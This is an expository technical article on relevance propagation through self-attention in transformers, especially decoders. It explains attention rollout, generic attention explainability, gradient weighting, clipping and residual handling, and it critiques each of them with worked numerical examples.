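# Relevance propagation through self-attention in decoder transformers

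## Background: attention, decoders and the search for relevant inputs

Relevance propagation estimates which parts of the input a transformer relied on to produce a particular output. Transformers are the neural networks behind chatbots and many systems that classify images or steer robots. They take their input as a sequence of tokens, such as word pieces, image patches or entries in a patient's record. Relevance propagation gives each token a score, and a heatmap of these scores over the input is called a relevance map. Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced the version now called generic attention explainability (GAE) in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021). GAE starts with an identity matrix and updates it at every attention layer.

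Suppose a language model receives the words "Maria left her umbrella on the train, and by the time she had walked home she was" and continues with "soaked". A relevance map for "soaked" might put 0.4 on "umbrella", 0.2 on "left", 0.15 on "walked" and almost nothing on "Maria". This would be a possible explanation of why the model wrote "soaked". Methods that produce such maps belong to a family called feature attribution, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define narrowly as methods that divide credit for a single prediction among the features of the input. An attribution of this kind is weaker than a causal claim about what the model would have written without the word "umbrella", and Sarpong and Commey argue that every method in the family rests on its own assumptions about what it means for a feature to matter.

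### Inside a transformer

The design comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who built it for machine translation. The network turns each token into a vector (512 numbers long in the original), adds information about the token's position, and sends all the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between positions. From the vector at each position, learned matrices produce a query, a key and a value, which are three further vectors. The dot product of position i's query with position j's key measures how well the two match. A function called softmax then exponentiates position i's scores and divides them by their sum, so that they become positive weights adding up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For all positions at once:

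A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Here Q and K hold the queries and keys, and d is the dimension of a key vector. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that the softmax saturates and its gradients nearly vanish. Row i of the attention map A contains the weights that position i gives to each position j. Multiplying A by the values V gives the output AV, whose rows are weighted sums of the value vectors.

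A layer runs several of these computations in parallel. Each is an attention head with its own learned matrices and therefore its own A; the original model had eight per layer. The layer joins the heads' outputs, applies one more matrix, and adds the result to the vector that came in. This addition, called the residual connection, preserves a token's existing content alongside what attention adds. A feed-forward network, with its own residual connection, then transforms each position separately. Information can therefore move between tokens only through attention, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*. This is why attention maps interest anyone looking for the inputs that mattered.

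After the last layer, one more matrix turns a position's vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those into probabilities. An explanation usually targets a single logit, y. The gradient of y with respect to a number inside the network is how fast y would change if that number moved slightly, and one backward pass computes it for every such number, including the entries of attention maps. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, which Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish from saliency, how much an input contributed given the value it had. Methods approximate saliency by multiplying the gradient by the input.

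### Encoders, encoder-decoders and decoders

In an encoder, every position attends to all the others, both before and after it. Much of the research below uses BERT, an early language model that is an encoder. Encoder classifiers commonly take their prediction from a special classification token included in the sequence with the words.

An encoder-decoder has two stacks of layers, one for each of two sequences, such as a German sentence and its English translation. The encoder processes the German sentence, and the decoder generates the English one. The decoder attends to its own words through self-attention and to the German sentence through cross-attention layers, whose queries come from the decoder and whose keys and values come from the encoder's output.

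A decoder-only model drops the encoder and the cross-attention. It keeps one sequence, prompt and answer together, and applies a causal mask: before the softmax, it sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weight zero. A position can then draw only on itself and on what came before, and A has nothing but zeros above its diagonal. With three tokens, and attention spread evenly over whatever is visible, the map looks like this:

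| | from token 1 | from token 2 | from token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| position 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| position 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

To generate text, the model converts the final vector at the last position into token probabilities, picks a token from them, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Barbero and colleagues describe this type of transformer as by far the most common in modern language models.

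### Faithful and plausible maps

Nearly everyone who reads the imagined map for "soaked" will find it sensible, because a person would also reason from the umbrella, but the model may not have done so. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's prediction. They worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model arrived at it.

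Jacovi and Goldberg also invent a system to show that an explanation can help users without being faithful. Its heatmaps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking maps and would make better decisions, though every map would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in tests of faithfulness. One can instead test whether the output depends on the highlighted tokens by erasing them and seeing whether the output changes. They expect no method to pass in every case and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness.

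Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, observe that a faithful map may also look wrong because it exposes a shortcut nobody wanted the model to take. There is no settled way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

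### Why attention weights are a poor guide

A row of an attention map is a list of positive numbers, one per token, that add up to 1. Because it has this form, people for some years read it as a list of importance scores.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks, an older design, with a single attention layer. They compared the weights with importance scores from gradients and found a rank correlation of about 0.37 on film reviews, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They then searched for different weights that would keep the output the same. In one hostile review, the model had attended mostly to "waste", but shifting the attention to other words, including "was", left the predicted score at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations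 but objected to the search because it changed each review's weights independently of the network that had learned to produce them. They managed to train whole models that attended differently while making the same predictions. However, a simpler network guided by those models' weights did much worse on three of four datasets than one guided by the original weights. They argue that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

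That defence of reading off the attention weights is fair for a model with one attention layer, but it is considerably weaker for a transformer, which has dozens of layers with many heads each.

Attention heads differ in importance. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, the standard score for translation quality. The heads that remained longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. A plain average over heads gives these the same weight as the heads the model can do without.

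Depth also makes attention weights hard to interpret. By the middle of the stack, the vector at the position of "umbrella" no longer represents that word alone, because earlier layers have mixed in information from other words. A weight in layer 20 therefore identifies a position, but not the input words that contributed to the vector there. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested this in a six-layer model that had to decide whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared the results with the attention weights. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

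Finally, a token's contribution to the output at a position depends on its transformed value vector as well as its attention weight. The output is the sum of these vectors multiplied by their weights, so a large weight on a very small vector adds almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that BERT systematically puts heavy attention on separator tokens and punctuation, whose vectors are small enough to cancel most of the effect. Decoders do the same with the first token of the sequence. It receives 52% of all attention in GPT2-Medium, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024), and almost 80% in a typical prompt in the largest Llama 3.1 model, according to Barbero and colleagues, who think this lets a head do almost nothing when no update is needed. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token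 Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, found that the first token's value vector was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in five open models. A heatmap of raw attention in such a model would therefore make the start-of-text marker look far more important than it is.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a repair for the mixing problem, which they called attention rollout. Write M₁ for the first layer's attention maps averaged over heads, M₂ for the second layer's, and so on up to M_L. Ignoring everything except attention and the residual connection, a layer turns its input X into X + MX, which is (I + M)X, where I is the identity matrix. Stacking the layers means multiplying these factors:

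rollout = (I + M_L) ⋯ (I + M₂)(I + M₁)

Entry (i, j) of the product sums every path by which information from token j could have reached position i, weighting each path by the attention along it. Abnar and Zuidema also halve each factor so that the rows still sum to 1, which does not change the ranking of tokens. On the verb task, which used a small model, rollout at the last layer correlated much better with the blanking scores than raw attention did (0.71 against 0.29). On a version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, they compared both methods with input gradients instead, and the correlations were too low to be of much use (0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention).

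Rollout has two faults that tuning cannot fix, both identified by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. First, its formula contains no target, so it returns the same map whether we ask why the model favoured "soaked" or what supported "dry". Second, attention weights are never negative, so a word that pushed the model away from its answer gains relevance just as a supporting word does, and contributions that should cancel add up instead. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) accepts the first point but still uses rollout as a close readout of how a vision transformer routes information, a purpose for which the missing target does no harm.

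Decoders add a further problem, which Abnar and Zuidema foresaw. The mask alone makes rollout shift credit towards the first token as layers are added. If every layer uses the three-token map above, with the halved factors, one layer of rollout gives the last position 1/6 from token 1, 1/6 from token 2 and 2/3 from itself. After two layers the shares are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. After twelve, token 1 holds 0.94 of the total, even though every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it. This happens because token 1 can attend only to itself, while every other position passes some of its share towards token 1 at each layer. Abnar and Zuidema advised correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

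Something similar can happen without a mask. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, studied transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements and found that the rows of the rollout matrix grew more alike with depth. When the rows are nearly equal, rollout gives almost the same input scores for every position. They recommend rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads but decline to call it a faithful attribution, because it leaves out the value vectors, the normalisation steps and the feed-forward layers.

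Abnar and Zuidema published rollout in May 2020 and suggested at the end of the paper that a later method might use gradients to adjust the attention weights. Chefer and colleagues did this in December 2020 by combining gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the output score backwards through every layer using rules meant to preserve its total. LRP requires a custom implementation of every layer. In March 2021 the same three researchers introduced GAE, which replaces the LRP scores with attention maps and extends the procedure to cross-attention. GAE needs only "a few simple hooks" on the attention modules.

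## The relevance matrix: starting from the identity and updating layer by layer

Like rollout, GAE follows information through the layers, but it uses a gradient-weighted attention matrix Ā for each layer instead of the averaged attention map. To build Ā, GAE multiplies each head's attention by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. A large entry in row i and column j means that position i drew on position j in that layer in a way that supported the target. GAE combines the matrices from all layers into a single relevance matrix R, whose row i scores every input token's relevance to position i.

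### The starting value and the update rule

Before the first attention layer, the vector at each position comes from the token there and from no other token. Chefer and colleagues call the tokens "self-contained" at this stage and start R as the identity matrix, so that each token has relevance 1 to its own position and 0 to every other. Each layer then updates R, beginning with the layer nearest the input:

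R ← R + ĀR

The update adds the sum of Āᵢₖ × Rₖⱼ over all positions k to each entry Rᵢⱼ. Suppose position 9 draws on position 5 with a weight of 0.2, and row 5 of R already gives "umbrella" a relevance of 0.3. Position 9 then gains 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for "umbrella" through position 5. Multiplying by R assigns relevance to the input tokens whose content had already reached position 5.

After the first layer, R is I + Ā₁. The second layer gives

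R = (I + Ā₁) + Ā₂(I + Ā₁) = I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₂Ā₁

Each of these four terms covers one set of routes from an input token to a position after layer 2:

| Term | What carries the token through layer 1 | What carries it through layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| I | residual connection | residual connection |
| Ā₁ | attention | residual connection |
| Ā₂ | residual connection | attention |
| Ā₂Ā₁ | attention | attention |

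Entry (i, j) of Ā₂Ā₁ sums over all two-step routes from token j to position i, one for each possible intermediate position.

Because R + ĀR is the same as (I + Ā)R, each layer simply multiplies R by one more factor. After L layers,

R = (I + Ā_L) ⋯ (I + Ā₂)(I + Ā₁)

Multiplying this out produces 2ᴸ terms, one for each way of choosing between the residual connection and attention at every layer. A 32-layer model has over four billion terms, but computing R takes only one matrix multiplication per layer. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) applies the same product, with plain attention maps, to a two-layer causal transformer and interprets its entries the same way.

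Adding ĀR to R at every layer computes the full matrix product across the layers, but the two ways of writing the rule have caused some confusion. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025), a method for explaining the answers of vision-language models, recommends "additive accumulation" instead of the full product, which it describes as numerically unstable and prone to building up noise. Since the two are equivalent, if GAE behaves better than rollout in deep models, the difference must come from the entries of Ā.

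The order of the factors matters because matrix multiplication is not commutative. Suppose there are three tokens. In layer 1, position 2 draws on position 1 with weight 0.5. In layer 2, position 3 draws on position 2 with weight 0.4. All other entries are zero. Then Ā₂Ā₁ gives token 1 a relevance of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to position 3. The reverse product, Ā₁Ā₂, gives it zero, because position 3 would draw on position 2 before anything from token 1 had arrived there.

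This mistake is easy to make when copying formulas from papers. In their 2020 method, Chefer and colleagues write the factor for layer 1 on the left, which is correct only because they number the layers from the output backwards. Applying the formula with the usual numbering gives the wrong product, and the resulting heatmap may still look normal.

### The identity as a residual connection

GAE uses the identity matrix in two ways. It is the starting value of the relevance matrix, before any layer is applied, and it appears in every factor I + Ā, where it represents the residual connection, as in rollout. Chefer and colleagues kept the identity in each factor in 2020 "to avoid self inhibition", meaning that a token should not lose its own content whenever its position attends to others.

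The second job is indispensable. Chefer and colleagues replaced R with ĀR at each layer, instead of adding ĀR to R, in LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images. They then removed words from the questions in order of relevance and measured the area under the accuracy curve. With the normal rule, the area was 21.6 when the most relevant words were removed first and 48.7 when the least relevant were removed first. Without the residual term, it was 41.7 in both orders, so the ranking contained no useful information about which words mattered.

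The weight of 1 for the residual connection is an assumption. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured the connection's actual share in encoders. They split the vector that leaves each attention block into a sum of one part per input vector, then compared the length of the part from other positions with that of the part from the position itself. On average, other positions accounted for 18.8% in BERT-base and 16.2% in a related model, RoBERTa-base. Rollout's equal weighting of attention and residual would give 48.6% and 47.9%.

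The share varies widely around these averages, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base, depending on the token and the layer. Kobayashi and colleagues also compared five sizes of BERT and found more mixing in models with fewer layers, from 37% in the tiny version down to 15% in the large one. No constant can fit all of these, but *GlobEnc* (2022) reports that a fixed half-and-half split still improved token attributions on every dataset compared with leaving the residual out, and that a share measured from the model improved them further. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, likewise measure interactions between tokens over the whole attention block, including the residual connection and normalisation.

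GAE fixes the residual at 1, so the split between residual and attention depends on the size of Ā, and therefore on the gradient, rather than being half and half. To match the 18.8% measured in BERT-base, the entries for other positions in a row of Ā would have to sum to about 0.23, but the method does nothing to bring them near that value. Explaining 2y instead of y leaves the model's computation unchanged but doubles every Ā. Routes with one attention step then count twice as much and routes with two steps count four times as much, while the identity stays at 1.

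In the modern decoders that *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) examines, each attention and feed-forward layer takes a normalised copy of the residual stream (the running vector at each position) as input and adds its output to the original. A coefficient of 1 is therefore correct for the addition, but a token's share of the result still depends on the lengths and directions of the vectors. In Llama 3.1 70B, the angle between the layers' output and the stream's existing content changes sharply around the middle of the network. A layer whose output points against the stream erases some of the stream's content. GAE cannot represent this because its updates never subtract anything from R.

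The product omits feed-forward and normalisation layers, which treats them as if they passed each token's content through unchanged, on the grounds that only attention moves information between positions. But once a position's vector holds content from several tokens, a feed-forward layer can amplify one token's content and suppress another's. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) found that feed-forward and normalisation layers in particular parts of the network largely control how tokens mix, both in encoders like BERT and in causal language models. The gradients in Ā reduce the problem because they depend on everything between an attention map and the output, including the feed-forward layers, but they don't change the identity terms.

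The total of R also grows from layer to layer, because GAE only adds non-negative amounts. By contrast, rollout with halved factors keeps every row sum at 1, and the LRP step in the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues keeps total relevance at 1 in every layer. A GAE score of 0.06 for "umbrella" therefore does not mean 6% of the total relevance, and a score of 0.03 in another prompt would not show that "umbrella" mattered half as much there. Dividing a row by its sum gives shares without changing the ranking of tokens, but the sum still depends on the scale of the gradients.

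### Why the diagonal dominates

The entries of Ā are usually small, as Chefer and colleagues note, because each is an attention weight multiplied by a gradient. A single weight in one head of one layer rarely has much influence on a logit. For example, an attention weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.05 gives a product of 0.005. If 8 of 32 heads have that product and the rest are zero after clipping, the average over heads is 0.00125. The diagonal of R starts at 1 because R is initialized to the identity, and it never falls below 1 because Ā has no negative entries.

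This effect is hard to see in an encoder that classifies text, because the readout row belongs to the classification token. The oversized entry is that token's relevance to itself, which a heatmap over the words can leave out. In a decoder, the readout row belongs to an ordinary position, often the last word of the prompt. If the heatmap's colours run from zero to the highest score, that word gets the strongest colour and the rest of the prompt looks blank.

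Small entries also affect the ranking of the other tokens. In a 24-layer model where every row of every Ā sums to 0.01, each row of R would sum to 1.01²⁴, or about 1.27. Of this, 1 comes from the identity, 0.24 from routes with a single attention step, and only 0.03 from all longer routes. With plain attention maps, whose rows sum to 1, the total would be 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, and single-step routes would contribute only 24 of it.

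So when its entries are this small, GAE comes close to adding up the layers' matrices:

R ≈ I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + ⋯ + Ā_L

This probably protects GAE from some of the noise that accumulates in rollout, but it also makes GAE worse at capturing indirect influence, which was the appeal of the matrix product. If "umbrella" influenced the last position only through "home", its entire score comes from routes with at least two attention steps, and GAE gives those routes very little weight.

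### Attempts to restore the balance

Chefer and colleagues correct for small entries only in GAE's cross-attention layers, so a model with self-attention alone never uses this normalisation. They subtract the identity from R, divide each row of the remainder by its sum, and add the identity back. Each token then has 1 for itself and a total of 1 for everything that attention brought in, which is the same equal weighting as in rollout. They also used relevance maps to outline objects with DETR, an encoder-decoder that detects objects in images, and average precision fell from 13.1 to 11.7 when they left the normalisation out.

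In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) use a variant for decoders that normalises at every layer. They add the identity to the gradient-weighted attention and then divide each row by its sum, which they say stabilises the product in deep models. The division keeps each row's total at 1 but does little to balance the identity against the attention, because the identity has already been added. If the attention in a row sums to 0.01, the identity still makes up 99% of the row after the division. They also allow the product to cover only the last few layers. This saves time, but the product then starts from the identity at a depth where the positions have already exchanged information and are no longer self-contained.

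Another option is to remove each token's relevance to itself. Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, explain the actions of a robot model that takes in camera images and instructions. They set the diagonal of R to zero after the last self-attention layer, arguing that it would inflate every token's own score and reduce the weight given to other tokens' influence. They keep the diagonal until then because removing it earlier would cut the residual routes that later layers depend on.

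This is a crude fix for a decoder's readout row. If a model continues "New" with "York", the word "New" clearly matters, and its content may reach the output mostly through the residual connection. Keeping the diagonal always gives "New" a score of at least 1, and dropping the diagonal always gives it zero, so neither score measures the word's influence.

The rule printed in both *GLIMPSE* and *GRAF-VLA* shifts the balance in the other direction. Shen first adds the identity to the layer's weighted attention matrix and then adds the product with R to the old R, and Agrawal and colleagues do the same. In the notation used here, with each layer's extra weight folded into Ā, the update is

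R ← R + (I + Ā)R = (2I + Ā)R

The identity now counts twice, which doubles the weight of the residual connection relative to attention. Unlike doubling all of R at every layer, this can change the ranking. If the code follows the printed formula, routes with several attention steps lose still more of their influence.

### Weighted relevance accumulation

The most direct reply to the residual problem came in 2023. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation*, objected that earlier methods simply add the relevance from before attention to the relevance from after it, whatever the importance of each. They replaced the sum with a weighted average:

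R ← αR + βĀR, with β = 1 − α

Here Ā is also normalised so that each of its rows sums to 1. Because R starts as the identity, the rows of R then sum to 1 at every layer too.

The weight α comes from the token vectors. Let Y be the vectors that enter the attention layer and Y′ the vectors that attention produces from them. Huang and colleagues multiply every number in Y by the gradient of the target with respect to it, set negative products to zero, and do the same for Y′. For each pair of matching entries they then compute

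(∇Y ⊙ Y)⁺ / [(∇Y ⊙ Y)⁺ + (∇Y′ ⊙ Y′)⁺]

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry and ⁺ means that negative values become zero. The average over all entries is α, a single number for the layer. If the incoming vectors matter four times as much as the output of attention at every entry, α is 0.8, and the old relevance keeps 80% of the weight.

To test the rule, Huang and colleagues built a model that answers questions about images, with a small trained transformer on top of frozen image and text encoders. They then removed tokens in order of relevance on 10,000 held-out questions. For question words, the measured α gave better rankings than a fixed α of 0.5, whether the most or least relevant words were removed first. The method also beat rollout on image patches and GAE on words. They present these results as curves without summary figures and do not report beating GAE on images. They acknowledge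 that the method takes more time.

The comparison with 0.5 supports measuring the balance instead of fixing it at one half. It is weaker evidence against GAE, which has no such split. A single α per layer is also coarse, given the spread that Kobayashi and colleagues found between tokens. Row normalisation also hides differences between layers, because the rows sum to 1 whether a layer's attention barely affected the target or determined the answer. Only β distinguishes the two cases. Huang and colleagues seem aware of this problem. For a separate map of how words and image patches interact, they omit the normalisation so that the matrices preserve differences in importance between layers.

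### Cross-attention and the decoder-only case

The rest of GAE's machinery deals with models that keep two sequences apart. For an encoder-decoder, Chefer and colleagues maintain three matrices: R_ee for the encoder's tokens, R_dd for the decoder's, and R_de for the relevance of encoder tokens to decoder positions. The first two start as identity matrices. R_de starts at zero, because the decoder has seen nothing of the encoder's sequence before the first cross-attention layer. At such a layer the update is

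R_de ← R_de + (R̄_dd)ᵀ Ā R̄_ee

where the bars on R mark the row normalisation described above and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The two outer factors account for the mixing that has already taken place within each sequence. When the decoder's self-attention later mixes its own positions, it also mixes whatever they have taken from the encoder, so R_de receives the update R_de ← R_de + ĀR_de. Models in which two sequences attend to each other need one more rule, for information that leaves a sequence and returns to it through the other.

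A decoder-only model has one sequence, which in a vision-language model of this type also includes the image patches. One square matrix R therefore covers every pair of tokens, whether words or patches, and the only update rule needed is R ← R + ĀR. Chefer and colleagues had already used this rule alone for VisualBERT, an encoder that reads image regions and words together. *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* (2024) applied the same method to a decoder that recommends treatments for sepsis, starting R as the identity and updating it at each self-attention layer.

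## Weighting attention by gradients and clipping negative values

The update R ← R + ĀR is the same for every prediction, so whatever ties a relevance map to one particular output has to come from Ā. For each layer, Chefer and colleagues compute

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

where ∇A contains the derivative of the target y with respect to every attention weight. The clipping, marked by ⁺, comes before the average over heads.

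### What the gradient measures

A head's output at position i is a weighted sum of value vectors:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ

Raising Aᵢⱼ by a small amount, with the other weights held fixed, moves oᵢ by that amount times vⱼ. The effect on y then depends on how sensitive y is to oᵢ. Write gᵢ for the gradient of y with respect to oᵢ, a vector with one entry for each number in oᵢ. By the chain rule,

∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ = gᵢ · vⱼ

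*FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a faster way to compute attention. It contains the same expression because training a transformer also requires it. The dot product is positive when token j's value vector points in a direction that would raise y at position i, and negative when it points in a direction that would lower it.

Multiplying this rate by Aᵢⱼ estimates how much the link contributes to y. This is gradient times input, with the attention weight as the input. *LeGrad*, a later gradient-based method for vision transformers, justifies using attention gradients with a first-order approximation, in which a small change in the attention map changes y by about the gradient times that change. Deleting a link changes its weight by −Aᵢⱼ, so under this approximation, deleting it lowers y by Aᵢⱼ(gᵢ · vⱼ). If the last position gives "umbrella" an attention weight of 0.5 and gᵢ · vⱼ is 0.4, the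 link contributes an estimated 0.2 to the logit of "soaked".

The estimate can be far off because going from 0.5 to zero is a large change and the layers between the head and the logit are nonlinear. If two heads bring in the same information and either would be enough on its own, both gradients may be close to zero even though deleting both heads would change the answer.

Still, gᵢ · vⱼ addresses one of the main objections to raw attention, since it shrinks along with the value vector. The first token of a prompt may receive most of a head's attention, but if its value vector is short, the product will usually be small. *LeGrad* reports something similar for "register" tokens in vision transformers, which receive a lot of attention while their gradients stay near zero. The correction is incomplete because GAE multiplies the gradient by the attention weight again, and a very large weight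 can offset a small gradient. When *LeGrad* compared maps for the word "basket" in a photograph, GAE's map only slightly emphasised the basket and had bright spots scattered around it. *LeGrad* attributes this to the raw attention weights and builds its own maps from clipped gradients alone.

### Telling outputs and heads apart

gᵢ depends on which output we explain, while the attention maps do not. If the head that puts 0.5 on "umbrella" has a gᵢ · vⱼ of 0.4 when y is the logit of "soaked" and −0.3 when y is the logit of "dry", GAE records 0.2 for "soaked" and 0 for "dry". Rollout would use 0.5 for both. Chefer and colleagues' 2020 paper shows that relevance can also differ by target within a single word. BERT splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and in the paper's maps for a film review, the two pieces supported opposite verdicts.

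The gradient also gives more weight to heads that affect the target. Suppose a second head gives "umbrella" the same weight of 0.5, but its output barely affects the target. Then gᵢ · vⱼ might be 0.002, and the product 0.001, compared with 0.2 for the first head. A plain average would count the two heads equally. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out that the gradient has another advantage over rollout because it reflects the nonlinear layers after the attention map.

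In 2020, Chefer and colleagues tested how much the gradient helps by replacing it with plain attention in their earlier method. The results got modestly worse. The overlap between their maps and hand-drawn outlines of objects fell from 61.95% to 59.88%, and the area under the accuracy curve when they masked the most relevant pixels first, where lower is better, rose from 17.03 to 18.23. But that method also used LRP scores, which already measure how much each head matters, so GAE probably depends more on its gradients than that method did.

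### The LRP scores that GAE dropped

LRP assigns the target a relevance of 1, then divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has relevance 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs get 0.45 and 0.15, which still add up to 0.6. Repeating this step back to the input divides the original relevance of 1 among the tokens.

This scheme fails in two parts of a transformer. Attention multiplies A by V, and both were computed in earlier steps, so both should receive relevance. The standard rule gives the full amount to each, which doubles the total. Residual connections cause a different problem because they add vectors that may nearly cancel. If 101 and −100 are added and their sum has relevance 1, the proportional shares are 101 and −100. The total is still right, but the individual scores are far larger than the total, and they grow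 over many layers. Chefer and colleagues solved both problems in 2020 by rescaling the two branches so that their totals add up to the relevance that arrived and each total lies between zero and that amount.

Their procedure gives each attention map a matrix of relevance scores with the same shape as A. Call it Rᴬ. The 2020 method then uses

(∇A ⊙ Rᴬ)⁺

and GAE replaces Rᴬ with A. That is the only difference between the two methods in a model with self-attention alone.

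The LRP scores are laborious to implement, and they made little difference when Chefer and colleagues compared the two methods on an image classifier. All four perturbation results changed by less than 0.7 points. *LeGrad* reran the comparison and also found tiny gaps, with the LRP version slightly better at identifying the most relevant pixels and GAE slightly better at identifying the least relevant ones.

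They conclude that LRP is unnecessary. This seems right for their own method, in which the gradient already largely determines which heads are chosen, but it doesn't show that LRP is unnecessary in general. Two methods can also get the same average score with different maps, and the comparisons involved encoders. Agrawal and colleagues describe a successor, AttnLRP, which has dedicated rules for softmax, the products inside attention and normalisation, and keeps the total relevance constant at every layer.

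### Clipping before averaging

Attention weights are never negative, so each product in GAE has the same sign as its gradient, and clipping the gradient first gives the same result as clipping the product. *Debunking Grad-ECLIP* (2026) writes GAE's formula with the gradient clipped first, and Sengupta and colleagues also clip the gradient in their version for decoders. With LRP scores the two methods would differ, because Rᴬ can be negative. A negative score times a negative gradient is positive, so clipping the product leaves it unchanged, while clipping the gradient first makes it zero.

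The order of clipping and averaging, on the other hand, matters a good deal. The table shows what happens to one link in a layer with two heads:

| Products in the two heads | Average, no clipping | Average, then clip | Clip, then average (GAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 and +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| +0.3 and −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| +0.3 and −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| −0.3 and −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
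| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, "umbrella" counts toward "soaked" in one head and against it in the other. Averaging first would make the word look as though the model had ignored it. GAE clips first, which keeps the positive contribution. The 2020 paper prints its formula with the clipping sign outside the average, which looks like the third column, but the 2021 paper states that negative contributions are removed before averaging and credits this order to the earlier method. Anyone who implements the 2020 formula as printed could easily get the wrong matrix.

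Clipping also prevents negative values in different layers from multiplying into positive relevance. *BEE* (2024) includes a variant, gradient rollout, that averages the gradient-weighted attention over heads without clipping and then multiplies the layers together. If a route has −0.2 in one layer and −0.2 in the next, its product is +0.04, and the token at the start of the route gains relevance. This gain doesn't make sense because both numbers already measure an effect on the final y, and both links lowered it. A double negative might make sense in other settings, since suppressing a suppressor helps.

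Clipping hides negative evidence, as the last two rows of the table show. A token whose contribution to the target is negative in every head gets a score of 0, the same as a token that no head used. If "train" lowers the logit of "soaked", perhaps because people on trains stay dry, the map leaves it blank, like the comma. Explaining −y as well recovers this evidence. It reverses every gradient, so GAE keeps only the links it clipped the first time, and the two maps can be compared side by side.

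The third row is more troubling because the link lowers y on balance, yet GAE gives it the same 0.15 as a link whose effects cancel. GAE clips each head in each layer separately, so a token can get a high score from many small positive products while larger negative ones are set to zero. Random variation accumulates in the same way. If the products for an unimportant link are normally distributed around zero, their average over many heads is close to zero without clipping, but about 0.4 of their standard deviation with it.

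*LeGrad* has the most direct evidence on whether clipping improves the maps. It varies the fraction of each negative gradient that it keeps, from 0 (full clipping) to 1 (no clipping). On a large vision transformer, both measures worsened steadily as this fraction rose. The area under the accuracy curve fell from 54.48 to 52.01 when the least relevant parts were removed first, where higher is better, and rose from 15.23 to 16.80 when the most relevant parts were removed first, where lower is better. On a still larger model, clipping raised the first area from 60.28 to 61.72 and left the second unchanged. *LeGrad* averages the layers instead of multiplying them, so double negatives cannot explain these results, and the results may not transfer to GAE. The tests also measure only whether the top-ranked parts support the chosen class, not whether the map finds the evidence against it. *Debunking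 Grad-ECLIP* keeps the signed gradient for maps from a model that matches images with captions, but it uses a single attention layer, treated as one head, so it avoids the problems caused by multiplying layers.

The meaning of the gradient's sign also depends on which quantity is differentiated. Chefer and colleagues differentiate the output score, so a positive gradient marks a link that supports the prediction. Sengupta and colleagues start from the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model becomes more confident in the chosen token. They describe the links they want to keep as useful for the prediction and having a large positive gradient, which is correct only if the code reverses the sign of the loss. Otherwise, clipping would discard the supporting links and keep the opposing ones, and the heatmap would not show the mistake.

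### How often the top token opposes the answer

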